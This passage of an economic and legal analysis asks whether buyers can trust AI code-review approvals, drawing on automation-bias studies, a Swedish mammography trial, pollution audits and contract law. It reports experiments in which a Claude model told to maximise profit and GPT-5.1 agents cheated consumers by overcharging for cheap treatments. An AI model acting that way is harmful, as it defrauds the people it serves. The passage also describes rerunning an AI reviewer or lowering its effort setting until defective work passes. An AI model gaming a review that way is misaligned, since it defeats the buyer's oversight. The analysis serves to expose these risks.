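| AI, then an engineer with undiminished attention | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| AI, then an engineer with reduced attention | 4.1 | 6.1 |
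| AI alone | 12 | 18 |

With a detection rate of 60%, the AI finds 18 defects, including 2.9 that the engineer would have missed. But the engineer is less attentive and misses an extra 2.2 of the 12 defects that the AI leaves, which cancels three-quarters of the benefit. With a detection rate of 40%, the AI finds only 1.9 defects that the engineer would have missed, while the less attentive engineer misses an extra 3.2, so more defects get through than without the AI. In both cases, far more defects get through if the company accepts changes on the AI's approval alone.

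### How good the AI has to be

The 53% threshold comes from students looking at circuit boards, and the threshold differs for other tasks. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

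In the code review experiment where developers started from ChatGPT's review, ChatGPT named 42% of the planted defects. Developers' finished reviews included 50% of the defects, with or without its help. If the developers who started from its review kept all of its correct findings, a rough estimate is that they found only about 14% of the defects it missed.

| Task | Person alone (h) | Person after the machine (h') | Threshold for r |
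|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards | 84% | 66% | 53% |
| Mammograms | 71% | 39% | 52% |
| Code review | 50% | 14% | 42% |

ChatGPT's detection rate was exactly at the threshold in the last row, meaning the finished reviews were no better or worse than those done without it. The 14% overstates the loss of attention if the defects ChatGPT missed were also harder for people to find.

In the first two rows, h covers only the items that the machine missed, but the formula needs the rate for all defects, which can be very different. In Skitka's flight simulation, students without the computer aid noticed 97% of the six events that the aid failed to announce, but responded correctly to only 83.7% of all 100 events. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the six unannounced events, so the threshold is 93% if h is 97% and 60% if h is 83.7%. The aid announced 94% of events, and students did better with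 it overall.

An AI reviewer can also more easily improve on people who find few defects alone. Human reviewers caught half of the real bugs that Yang and colleagues collected. If an AI review reduced that rate by the same proportion as in the circuit-board experiment, from 50% to 39%, the AI would need to catch only 18% of the bugs to make up for the drop. Most current AI reviewers with measured detection rates would clear that threshold, although several would fall short of the 53% threshold. A mediocre AI reviewer can therefore do more harm at a company with excellent human reviewers than at one whose engineers barely check the work.

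### Defects that people and the AI both miss

The figures for the example company are based on the assumption that the AI's misses are no harder for a person to find than other defects. If the AI and the engineer tend to miss the same defects, the AI adds less, because the engineer would have found many of the defects it finds anyway.

Suppose the engineer working alone still misses 4.8 of the 30 defects, but 3.6 of those are among the 12 that the AI also misses. Even at full attention, the engineer then leaves 3.6 defects instead of 1.9. If attention falls by the same proportion as in the circuit-board experiment, 5.4 defects remain. That is more than the 4.8 the engineer would miss working alone, even though the AI finds 60% of defects, which is above the earlier threshold of 53%. The formula still works, but h' is now 0.55, which raises the threshold to about 64%.

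There is evidence of this overlap in code. The best agent that Yang and colleagues tested found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers caught but only 64.2% of those they missed. So the human reviewers caught only about 36% of the bugs the agent missed, compared with half of all the bugs. They reviewed the code without the agent's help, so reduced attention cannot explain the difference.

The overlap looks larger in breast screening. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, a retrospective analysis of 1,254 cancers, reports that an AI system gave its highest risk score to 92.7% of the cancers radiologists found at screening, but to only 40.0% of interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings. Some interval cancers were probably not yet visible at screening, so the gap overstates how often the AI and the radiologists missed the same visible signs.

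### Whether checking less is a mistake

Checking an approved change less carefully can be sensible, because engineers find fewer defects per hour when they inspect changes that a good AI reviewer has approved. An engineer who carefully inspects 100 unreviewed changes at the example company finds about 25 defects, or one in every four changes. If the AI reviews those changes first and approves 75, an engineer who inspects the approved ones just as carefully finds about 10 defects, or one in every seven or eight changes.

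Suppose a careful inspection costs the company $200. Inspecting an unreviewed change is worthwhile if an undetected defect would cost more than about $800. For a change the AI has approved, that threshold rises to about $1,500. The table compares the company's monthly costs, excluding the AI tool and repairs. The AI again detects 60% of defects and wrongly flags seven sound changes.

| What the engineer inspects | Monthly cost if a defect costs $1,000 | Monthly cost if a defect costs $10,000 |
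|---|---|---|
| All changes, without AI review | $24,800 | $68,000 |
| All changes, carefully, after AI review | $21,900 | $39,200 |
| Only the changes that the AI flags | $17,000 | $125,000 |

Letting more defects through is not always a mistake by the buyer. If a defect costs $1,000, the company saves the most by not inspecting approved changes at all, even though 12 defects get through instead of 4.8. But if a defect costs $10,000, the same policy is by far the most expensive.

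This defence of checking less assumes that whoever saves the effort also bears the loss. An engineer may save an hour on each approved change while the company pays for the defects. If a defect costs the company $10,000 but the engineer feels only a tenth of that, through extra work or embarrassment, the engineer will treat it as a $1,000 defect and skip the inspection. This is reasonable for the engineer, but it costs the company about $86,000 a month more than careful inspection would.

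The defence also requires a real saving, but in the circuit-board and ChatGPT experiments, people who followed a machine were no faster than people working alone. They may have saved some mental effort, but an employer would have paid for the same hours and received a less attentive check.

A buyer who overestimates the AI reviewer can also inspect too little. If each defect costs $2,000, careful inspection of the changes this reviewer approves is worthwhile, because 16% of them are defective. A manager who thought only 5% were defective would stop the inspections.

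### An experiment on effort and trust

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) used an online fact-checking experiment to measure effort crowd-out, or how much less people check for themselves, and whether people made good use of the AI's output.

Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. For each one, they could see a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o that the statement was true, follow a link to a Google search and enter their own probability. The researchers had adjusted the AI's probabilities to match how often it was right, so about 80% of the statements it rated at 80% were true. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and more accurate probabilities gave them a better chance of winning $20. They learnt the right answer after every statement.

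In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements in July 2024. The researchers used the results to predict which ways of dividing the work between people and the AI would be most accurate. In September 2024, they tested five of these on new participants, who judged eight statements under each.

| Who decides | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability for each statement | 68.9% |
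| People, shown the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People, shown one of three broad AI ratings | 72.5% |
| AI when it is confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when it is confident, otherwise people shown its probability | 74.9% |

The AI alone would have been right about 73.3% of the time. Showing people its probability improved their answers, but they still did slightly worse than if they had copied it. They improved on the AI most when it was unsure. In the first stage, participants were right about 62% of the time on statements the AI rated at 50%, where following it would have been no better than chance. When its probability was below about 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it.

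People therefore under-responded to the AI, which seems to contradict the research on automation bias. Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of the problem to participants' overconfidence in their own information. In the first stage, 29% of the statements that people called definitely false were true. The researchers estimate that removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while getting people to weight the AI's probabilities correctly would add only 0.1. These estimates depend on a model of how people combine information, and the researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis. By contrast, an earlier study, in which Agarwal and Moehring also took part, found that radiologists judged the accuracy of their own information about correctly but gave the AI too little weight.

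Participants also worked less when they could see the AI's probability. They spent about 45 seconds on each statement instead of 48, and used outside sources for 63% of statements instead of 69%. The reduction was largest when the AI was confident. In the first stage, people spent about 40% less time on a statement that the AI rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 50%.

It is roughly sensible to put less effort into checking an answer that is almost certainly right, because there is less to gain. But a sensible person who skips the check would also accept the AI's answer, and participants often did not. The lost effort itself did little harm, with no clear overall fall in the quality of people's own information. For statements that the AI rated below 25%, the chance that a person's own information pointed to the right answer fell by 2.7 percentage points, but that estimate is imprecise.

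Crowd-out can be much stronger in other settings. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which more precise AI predictions reduced people's effort by nearly 40%, so people were more accurate overall with a less precise AI. If the example company's AI reviewer caught 70% of defects, up from 60%, but this led the engineer to catch only 50% of the rest, down from 66%, 4.5 defects would remain instead of 4.1.

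Fact-checking differs from inspecting a contractor's work in three relevant ways. Participants saw a reliable probability for every statement and soon learnt whether it had misled them, whereas an engineer who sees an approval usually gets no probability and may learn of a missed defect months later or never. Fact-checkers also had only a single claim to look up each time, while a defect can be anywhere in a software change.

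An engineer who under-responds to the AI reviewer by giving its approvals too little weight keeps looking for defects, which protects the company. But the same engineer may also dismiss correct flags, which the joint detection formula doesn't account for. If the engineer dismissed one in ten of the 18 correct flags and also paid less attention to approved changes, 5.9 defects would remain, compared with 4.8 for an engineer working alone.

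The researchers also estimated the effect of using a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With web search, it was right on 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements. They predict that accuracy would fall to 83.0% if people saw its probabilities and made every decision. The best division of work would leave 13.9% of statements to people and reach 86.7%, only 0.3 percentage points better than the AI alone. The researchers assumed that people would respond to the new model as they did to GPT-4o, but have not tested this. Their predictions suggest that as an AI improves, letting people overrule it can lower accuracy as well as raise it.

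### Breast screening with fewer human readings

The strongest evidence that AI can safely replace some human checking comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading...* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI.

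In the AI group, one radiologist read mammograms with low or intermediate risk scores on a scale of 1 to 10, and two read those with high scores. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University, which led the trial. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness of AI-assisted digital...* reports that the system's designers set the scale so that about a tenth of mammograms receive each score. Giving a second reading only to those with a score of 10 would reduce total readings by about 45%, close to the 44% reduction in the trial.

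| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are the closest equivalent to undetected defects. The Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* presents the difference as a 12% reduction, but it could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial did establish that the rate was not more than 20% higher with AI, the limit the researchers had set beforehand.

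The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening (338 compared with 262), but the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives or lead to unnecessary treatment, but the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

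MASAI does not show that the radiologists stayed fully attentive. They may have overlooked more of the cancers that the AI missed, as the readers in the eye-tracking study did, but found enough others with the help of the AI's marks to make up for it. The joint detection formula allows for this. The joint result matters more to a patient or buyer than the human reviewer's attention, but the result in Sweden depended on conditions that many buyers do not meet.

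A radiologist still read every mammogram, and the AI replaced only the second human reading of lower-risk cases. The software equivalent would be a company that has two engineers inspect every change and drops the second engineer on changes the AI rates as low-risk. The example company has only one engineer to begin with.

The risk left after a low score was also very small. Fewer than 1% of the women in the AI group were diagnosed with cancer at screening or within the next two years, whereas 16% of the changes the AI approves at the example company are defective. Earlier studies had shown that the score could identify mammograms on which the system could safely replace one of two radiologists. In the Norwegian analysis, mammograms with a score of 5 or lower made up more than half of the total but contained only 1.6% of the cancers found at screening. Few buyers have comparable evidence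 about their AI reviewer.

The AI's output was also easy to check. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that AI helps in this kind of task because it points to a specific place that a radiologist can quickly inspect. The review calls this a hypothesis, and it applies more to what the AI marks than to what it leaves unmarked. An approval of a whole software change doesn't point to a specific place to inspect.

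Sweden's programme had experienced radiologists and standardised equipment. The founder of an Indian company that sells radiology AI told The Telegraph India that the results would be hard to reproduce in India, where image quality varies widely between hospitals.

Other prospective studies combined AI and radiologists differently and had results in the same direction. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which an AI and one radiologist found at least about as many cancers as two radiologists. In the Korean AI-STREAM study, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 women. The review advises against combining these results with MASAI's because the studies asked different questions.

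Some researchers propose giving AI a larger role than it had in MASAI. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of past scans in which the AI reads first and radiologists see only the high-risk scans, so the others get no human reading. This would cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. This approach is much closer than MASAI's to accepting software on an AI's approval, but the figures don't come from a trial that followed patients.

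## Does the supplier have a reason to obtain approvals instead of fixing defects?

A supplier has a reason to seek approvals instead of fixing defects if the buyer pays for approved work and seldom finds out what the reviewer missed. The supplier then earns as much from a defective change that passes as from a sound one, and getting the defective change past the reviewer may take much less work than repairing it.

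Suppose that fixing a flagged defect costs the contractor in the running example $500, running the AI reviewer again costs $5, and the reviewer catches 60% of defects. If runs are independent, a defective change resubmitted without a fix passes after 2.5 runs on average, which costs about $13. But if the company later finds the defect, the contractor loses $1,000 in extra work and goodwill. Fixing defects is therefore cheaper only if the company finds at least about half of those that pass.

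In the earlier example, an engineer who inspected every approved change found 66% of the remaining defects, enough to make fixing them worthwhile for the contractor. If the engineer inspects only half of the approved changes, the figure falls to 33%, and rerunning the review becomes the cheaper option. A buyer who inspects less because of the approvals therefore also gives the supplier less reason to fix defects.

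### Moral hazard and credence goods

Moral hazard arises when one party decides how much care to take and another, who cannot observe that decision, bears part of the loss from carelessness. *Experts vs. discounters* (2009) gives the example of a mechanic whose diagnosis takes effort that the customer cannot see.

The contractor may also stop testing changes before submitting them if the company asks only for an AI approval. If the share of submitted changes that are defective then rises from 30% to 50%, the chance that an approved change is defective rises from 16% to 31%, even though the reviewer's detection and false alarm rates are the same as before. A buyer who measured those two rates but kept using the old defect rate would not notice the increase.

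The buyer's difficulty in judging the work makes this worse. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence goods" for goods and services whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after using them. The term added to an existing classification of search goods, which a buyer can judge before paying, and experience goods, which a buyer can judge only by using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good.

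Repairs are a standard example of a credence good. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) note in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that a customer may still worry after paying the bill that the expert charged for work never done or did work that wasn't needed.

Software is partly an experience good and partly a credence good. The company will probably notice a wrong total on its invoices within a month or two, but a security flaw may stay hidden for years. The approval is even harder to judge. Whether an approved change works or fails, the company still doesn't know if the review was thorough, because a careless review can approve working code and a thorough one can miss a defect.

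### Reviewing the same change until it passes

An AI reviewer can give different verdicts on the same work, so a supplier can run the review several times and report only the approval. If the reviewer catches a defect with probability r in each independent run, the unfixed work passes at least once in n runs with probability 1 − rⁿ. If r is 60%, this probability is 40% for one run and 1 − 0.6³ = 78% for three.

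The table shows what happens at the example company if the contractor resubmits every flagged change without altering it, up to a set number of runs. The reviewer's false alarm rate is again 10%.

| Runs allowed | Chance that a defective change passes | Defective changes approved, of 30 | Sound changes approved, of 70 | Risk on an approved change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 12 | 63 | 16% |
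| 2 | 64% | 19 | 69 | 22% |
| 3 | 78% | 24 | 70 | 25% |
| 5 | 92% | 28 | 70 | 28% |
| 10 | 99% | 30 | 70 | 30% |

After ten runs, an approval is almost no evidence that a change is free of defects, because the reviewer has by then approved nearly every change. The contractor has not had to falsify any of these approvals.

The review history can greatly affect how likely an approved change is to be defective. Suppose the reviewer flags a change twice and then approves it, with no edits in between. Each flag multiplies the odds of a defect by 0.6/0.1, and the approval multiplies them by 0.4/0.9. Together they raise the odds from 30:70 to 480:70, so the change has an 87% chance of being defective. A company that sees only the final approval and assumes it came from a single run would put the risk at 16%.

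Real runs are less independent than this, because a model rereading the same code is likely to miss the same subtle defects and catch the same obvious ones each time. Suppose the reviewer always catches 12 of the 30 defective changes, always misses 6, and catches each of the other 12 half the time. Its detection rate is still 60%, but it approves 55% of the defective changes at least once in three runs, rather than the 78% expected if runs were independent. False alarms may also recur on the same sound changes, which would make two flags weaker evidence of a defect than the calculation above suggests.

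Dong's results on short Python programs suggest the same. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 11% of the defective programs in a single reading and 30% at least once in eight readings. If every defective program had had the same 11% chance of a flag in each reading, eight readings would have caught about 61%, so many of the programs had almost no chance of being flagged. But if the single reading was typical, the programs that Terra flagged at least once were flagged in only about three of the eight readings on average. A supplier could probably have got many of them approved by rerunning the review.

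A supplier can also make the runs less alike by rewording the description of the change, switching to another model or choosing a lower effort setting. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected far fewer wrong patches at low effort than at high effort, so a supplier who can choose the setting could obtain more approvals without rerunning the review.

A contractor can have an honest reason to rerun a review. The example reviewer flags 25 changes a month, 7 of which are sound, and a contractor who reads one of those 7 flags, finds it mistaken and runs the review again has done nothing wrong. To distinguish this from rerunning the review just to get an approval, the company needs a record of every run, including abandoned ones. The record should show the model, settings, instructions and findings, and what the contractor changed or concluded before the next run. A real repair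 after a flag is a good sign, but a different verdict on the same code needs an explanation.

### An experiment with buyers who could not judge the service

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) tested how people and language models behave when sellers know more than buyers. In the basic game, four experts competed for four consumers. Each consumer had either a big or a small problem, and only the expert knew which. The expert could provide an expensive treatment that solved both kinds or a cheap one that solved only the small kind. A consumer earned 10 if the expert solved the problem and nothing if not, minus the price either way. A consumer who stayed out of the market earned 1.6.

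When no rules constrain the experts, a purely selfish expert provides the cheap treatment and charges for the expensive one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this when Erlei told it to maximise the expert's payoff. Human experts were more honest. Each made decisions about four consumers, and about 70% of the experts cheated none of them, even though the game was anonymous and they would never meet the consumers again.

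Consumers trusted the AI experts less than the human ones. Without rules, 66% of consumers approached a human expert, compared with 44% to 50% for an AI expert. The market with human experts achieved 61% of the highest possible total earnings, and the one with AI experts 37% to 38%. The AI experts still earned more than the human ones, at the consumers' expense. A rule that let consumers see which treatment they had received did not help the market with human experts, perhaps because consumers still couldn't tell whether it was the right treatment. Similarly, a buyer with proof that an AI review took place can't tell from that proof whether the review was right.

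Erlei then let human experts delegate their decisions to the model. Most did, and more delegated when they could choose its objective. The two most popular objectives were maximising the expert's own payoff and maximising the total payoff of expert and consumer. About 20% chose fairness between expert and consumer. A small majority of those who delegated therefore chose an objective that took the consumer's payoff into account.

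Showing these choices to consumers made a large difference. The table gives the results without any rules on the experts.

| Result when experts chose the objective | Objective hidden | Objective shown |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers who approached any expert | 66% | 80% |
| Consumers who chose a selfish AI expert | 53% | 11% |
| Consumers who chose an AI expert that maximised the total payoff | 20% | 58% |
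| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 52% | 74% |

Selfish AI experts attracted the most consumers when their objective was hidden, probably because they set the lowest prices. Most consumers avoided them once the objective was visible.

In another version, every AI expert was selfish. Experts earned 1.9 each on average when this was hidden from consumers and 1.1 when consumers could see it, so sellers with a selfish AI had a clear reason not to disclose it. Consumers earned 1.2 when it was hidden, less than the 1.6 they would have received by staying out.

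The transparency in this experiment was stronger than most buyers could get, because every disclosed objective was true. Erlei warns that consumers would probably dismiss disclosures as not credible if nobody enforced them. The experts also did not know that consumers might see their choice, so the results do not show what sellers would choose if they expected scrutiny. The AI was an old model that set prices and provided the service but did not review anyone's work. Still, a contractor's review settings and history resemble the hidden objective, because they affect the quality the buyer receives and only the contractor can see them.

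### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay a reviewer comes from a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) covers 473 industrial plants that had to submit yearly pollution audits to the state regulator. Normally, each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

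As safeguards, the rules already required auditors to be recertified every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed them to be decertified for false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

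Independent engineers remeasured the pollution at a sample of plants under the normal system. For particulates from boiler chimneys, the auditors reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. The auditors reported 73% of readings just under the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% in the engineers' measurements. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

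For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers changed the system in several ways:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineers remeasured a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

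False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so better auditors choosing to work under the new system cannot explain the result. Some false reporting continued. Under the new rules, auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' measurements.

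The plants responded too, cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these plants had the most to lose from an honest report. The share of readings within the limit barely rose. Accurate review seems to have improved the underlying work mostly where a bad result had consequences.

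Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments had an effect of their own, but that step had no randomized comparison. Assigning a reviewer without checking its accuracy might achieve much less.

Unlike an auditor in Gujarat, who could gain future business by being lenient, an AI reviewer has no income to protect. The incentive for leniency lies with the supplier, who chooses the tool and its settings. The company that sells the tool may also have this incentive, since suppliers may prefer a tool that rarely holds up their work. A buyer could therefore tie the supplier's pay, rather than the reviewer's, to the accuracy of the approvals the supplier submits.

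Checking an approval is also harder than checking a pollution reading. The engineers could measure the same pollutant at the same chimney and compare the two numbers. In software, a second reviewer may find a different defect or disagree about what the contract required. The auditors in Gujarat falsified readings, but a contractor who reruns an AI review can submit a genuine approval. A rule against false reports would not stop this unless it also required the contractor to disclose the other runs.

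### Allegations about compliance certificates

A 2026 dispute over automated security compliance raises similar concerns, though it is not an established case of false assurance from an AI reviewer. The dispute involves SOC 2 reports, in which auditors assess a company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. Buyers often ask for one before trusting a supplier with their data. The start-up Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for these audits.

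Blasting News' *Scandalo Delve* (2026) reports that an anonymous author, DeepDelver, accused Delve of giving customers fabricated evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. DeepDelver also alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions before any independent review, and that 99.8% of the SOC 2 reports in a leaked set of drafts contained identical text, including the same grammatical errors.

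Delve denied issuing compliance reports, saying that independent, licensed auditors issue the final reports and opinions. It also said that it gives customers templates for documenting their processes, not pre-filled evidence. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* describes the allegations as disputed and the situation as unfolding. Neither account reports a finding by a court or regulator.

Even if true, the allegations describe fabricated evidence and auditors who approved reports without checking, not an AI reviewer that examined the work and missed something. DeepDelver also claimed that Delve used little AI. The dispute is more useful for showing what a buyer cannot see in a certificate. Someone who compared hundreds of reports might have been suspicious of the identical wording, but a buyer usually receives one report from each supplier.

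### When honest review pays

Many suppliers have good reasons to fix defects anyway. Most of the human experts in Erlei's game were honest even though they gained nothing from it. A contractor who wants next year's contract has more at stake than they did, and one with many clients may lose several over a single serious failure. Erlei cites a field experiment by Kerschbamer and colleagues in which online ratings improved outcomes for consumers, but giving consumers a way to diagnose the problem themselves did not.

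Repeat business does not always keep suppliers honest, at least between AI agents. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1 agents play both sides of a similar game for 16 rounds. Most of the AI consumers learnt to enter the market as prices fell, but AI experts without instructions to care about others kept trying to cheat them. Letting consumers recognise experts they had dealt with before had only small and inconsistent effects on honesty. The consumers paid attention mainly to low prices, even though they could tell from their earnings when an expert had left a problem unsolved.

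People may punish bad service more reliably than these agents did, and Erlei and Meub note that reputation had more consistent benefits in experiments with human participants. But reputation deters a supplier from leaving defects only if the buyer can discover them and trace them to the supplier. This deterrent also weakens as a relationship nears its end. In theory, a selfish expert who knows which round is last will cheat in that round. Consumers expect this, so the expert gains nothing from honesty in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A contractor on an open-ended contract has more reason to protect its reputation than one finishing a single project.

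A warranty can make defects expensive for the supplier even when its reputation is not at stake. A contractor that must pay to repair any defect that appears within a year has more reason to fix a likely invoicing error before delivery. The warranty is a weaker incentive to fix a security flaw that nobody notices in that time, and a liability cap may limit what the contractor pays even for defects that someone notices. In Erlei's game, requiring experts to solve the consumer's problem raised the human market's earnings from 61% to 84% of the maximum. That requirement was stronger than most warranties because consumers did not have to discover or prove anything.

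A buyer can also make fixing defects the cheaper option for the supplier by re-checking the work. Suppose the example company runs the same AI reviewer once on every change the contractor delivers as approved, at $5 per change. If the runs are independent, this catches 60% of the defects that passed because of reruns. Even before the company's engineer inspects any changes, the contractor can then expect to lose $600 on each flagged defect it leaves in, which is more than the $500 it would cost to fix. The re-checks cost the company less than $500 a month.

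This works only for defects that the reviewer sometimes catches. If the reviewer misses a defect every time, it will approve the change in the company's run just as it did in the contractor's. The contractor would have to find that defect through its own testing, which is the effort the company can't observe.

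## Who bears the loss from a defect that nobody caught?

The buyer usually bears most of the loss. After accepting the work, the buyer can no longer simply refuse it and generally has to prove that the work breached the contract. Even then, a liability cap may limit what the supplier pays. The company that sold the AI reviewer has usually disclaimed responsibility for what the tool misses. Legislators and courts developed most of these rules before AI reviewers existed, so predicting how a judge would treat an AI approval is partly guesswork.

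### What acceptance changes

In the United States, the rules on acceptance are clearest for goods. They come from Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that almost every state has enacted. Courts often treat ready-made software as goods. For custom software, many courts ask whether the buyer was paying mainly for a product or for labour. Article 2 may therefore not cover the example company's contract with its contractor, but many software contracts contain similar rules.

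Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-606* reproduces New York's version of the rules on how a buyer accepts goods. A buyer accepts by telling the seller, after a reasonable opportunity to inspect the goods, that they conform to the contract or that the buyer will keep them despite their faults. A buyer also accepts by failing to reject the goods after such an opportunity, or by doing something inconsistent with the seller's ownership. If these rules apply, a company that merges a contractor's change and ships it to customers has probably accepted it.

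The buyer needs only the opportunity to inspect. A company that could have read a change but relied on an AI approval has accepted it just as fully as one whose engineer spent an hour reading it. How much time is reasonable depends partly on the parties' past dealings and the customs of the trade, according to *Acceptance; Revocation of Acceptance*, a chapter of a US legal textbook. If the company has accepted every AI-approved change within a day for the past year, the contractor could argue that a day was long enough.

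Acceptance weakens the buyer's position in several ways under section 2-607, which appears in the New York State Senate's *Effect of Acceptance; Notice of Breach; Burden of Establishing Breach After Acceptance* (2014):

- The buyer can no longer reject the goods and must pay the contract price for them.
- The buyer must notify the seller within a reasonable time after it discovers a breach or should have discovered it. Otherwise, it loses every remedy.
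- The buyer has to prove the breach.

The buyer can still claim damages. Suppose the company accepts a change in March that wrongly removes its largest customer's discount, and the customer complains in September. The contractor may argue that the company should have noticed the mistake on the March invoices and is too late to claim. OregonLaws' *Effect of acceptance* cites a 1972 Oregon decision that timeliness is ordinarily a question of fact, so neither side could be sure of winning that argument.

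The AI reviewer's output could weaken the company's position. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, reviewers often named a defect in their feedback and accepted the patch anyway. If the company's own reviewer did this and nobody read the feedback, the contractor could argue the company should have discovered the defect on the day of the review. If an engineer did read it, the contractor could argue the company accepted the change knowing about the defect. A buyer who knowingly accepts defective goods can't undo the acceptance because of that defect, unless it reasonably assumed the seller would fix it.

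A buyer can revoke its acceptance of goods with some hidden defects, which gives it the same rights as if it had rejected them. Section 2-608, *Revocation of Acceptance in Whole or in Part* (New York State Senate, 2014), requires that the defect substantially reduce the value of the goods to the buyer. If the buyer didn't know about the defect, it must also have had a good reason to accept the goods, either that the defect was hard to discover or that the seller had given assurances.

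It may therefore matter who ran the review. If the contractor told the company that an AI reviewer had passed a change, the company can argue that this was an assurance from the seller. An approval from the company's own reviewer is not a seller's assurance, so the company would have to show that the defect was hard to discover. The contractor might reply that an engineer reading the change would have seen it.

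The company also has to revoke its acceptance within a reasonable time and before the goods change substantially for reasons other than their own defects. The second condition could be hard to meet with software, because the company's developers may have rewritten much of the surrounding code by the time someone notices a security flaw.

### Reports and other services

A consultant's report is a service, and so is much custom programming. In English law, section 13 of the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982 adds to business contracts for services a term requiring the supplier to use reasonable care and skill. The supplier's conduct matters more than the result, so a contractor that designs, tests and reviews a change competently but misses an obscure flaw may not have breached this term. It may still have breached a more specific promise in the contract, such as one that invoices will show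 the right discount.

An AI approval could help either side in such a dispute. The contractor could present it as a precaution that a careful developer takes. The buyer could reply that a careful developer would not have relied on a tool that misses 40% of defects, especially if the tool's maker also recommends human review. The buyer's argument would be stronger if the contractor had resubmitted the same code until it passed.

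English courts can reduce damages when the buyer's carelessness contributed to the loss, at least where the supplier's duty under the contract matches the duty of care it would owe without one. A buyer that promised to inspect each delivery but instead accepted everything an AI approved might recover only part of its loss.

### Acceptance tests and deemed acceptance

Business contracts often replace the general rules with their own procedure, such as an acceptance test, a set of checks that the work must pass before the buyer has to accept it. The company might require the invoicing software to produce the right totals for 200 sample orders. Passing the test often triggers payment and starts the warranty period.

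If the contract makes an AI approval the acceptance test, the contractor can demand acceptance of every change the reviewer passes. In the example, a reviewer with a 60% detection rate passes 12 defective changes a month. The company may still have a warranty claim, but it has lost its best chance to refuse the work before paying.

Under a deemed acceptance clause, the buyer is treated as having accepted the work after a certain event, even if the buyer never said so. A typical clause applies when the buyer doesn't reject the work in writing within ten working days, or when it starts using the work in its business. The clause protects suppliers from buyers who use the work for months while refusing to pay for it. But if the buyer's engineer sees an AI approval and puts off the inspection until next month, the deadline may pass before anyone decides whether to accept the work.

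### Liability caps

A buyer who proves a breach in time may still not recover the whole loss. The contract may cap the supplier's liability, often at the fee, and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. Suppliers have a reasonable argument for these terms, because a contractor who earns $2,000 for a change can't insure against or absorb a loss of several million dollars at that price. A buyer who wanted full cover would have to pay much more.

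Courts usually enforce liability caps between businesses. Article 2 of the UCC allows parties to limit remedies and exclude indirect losses, unless the exclusion is unconscionable or the limited remedy fails in its essential purpose. In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires many caps to be reasonable, particularly those in a supplier's standard terms.

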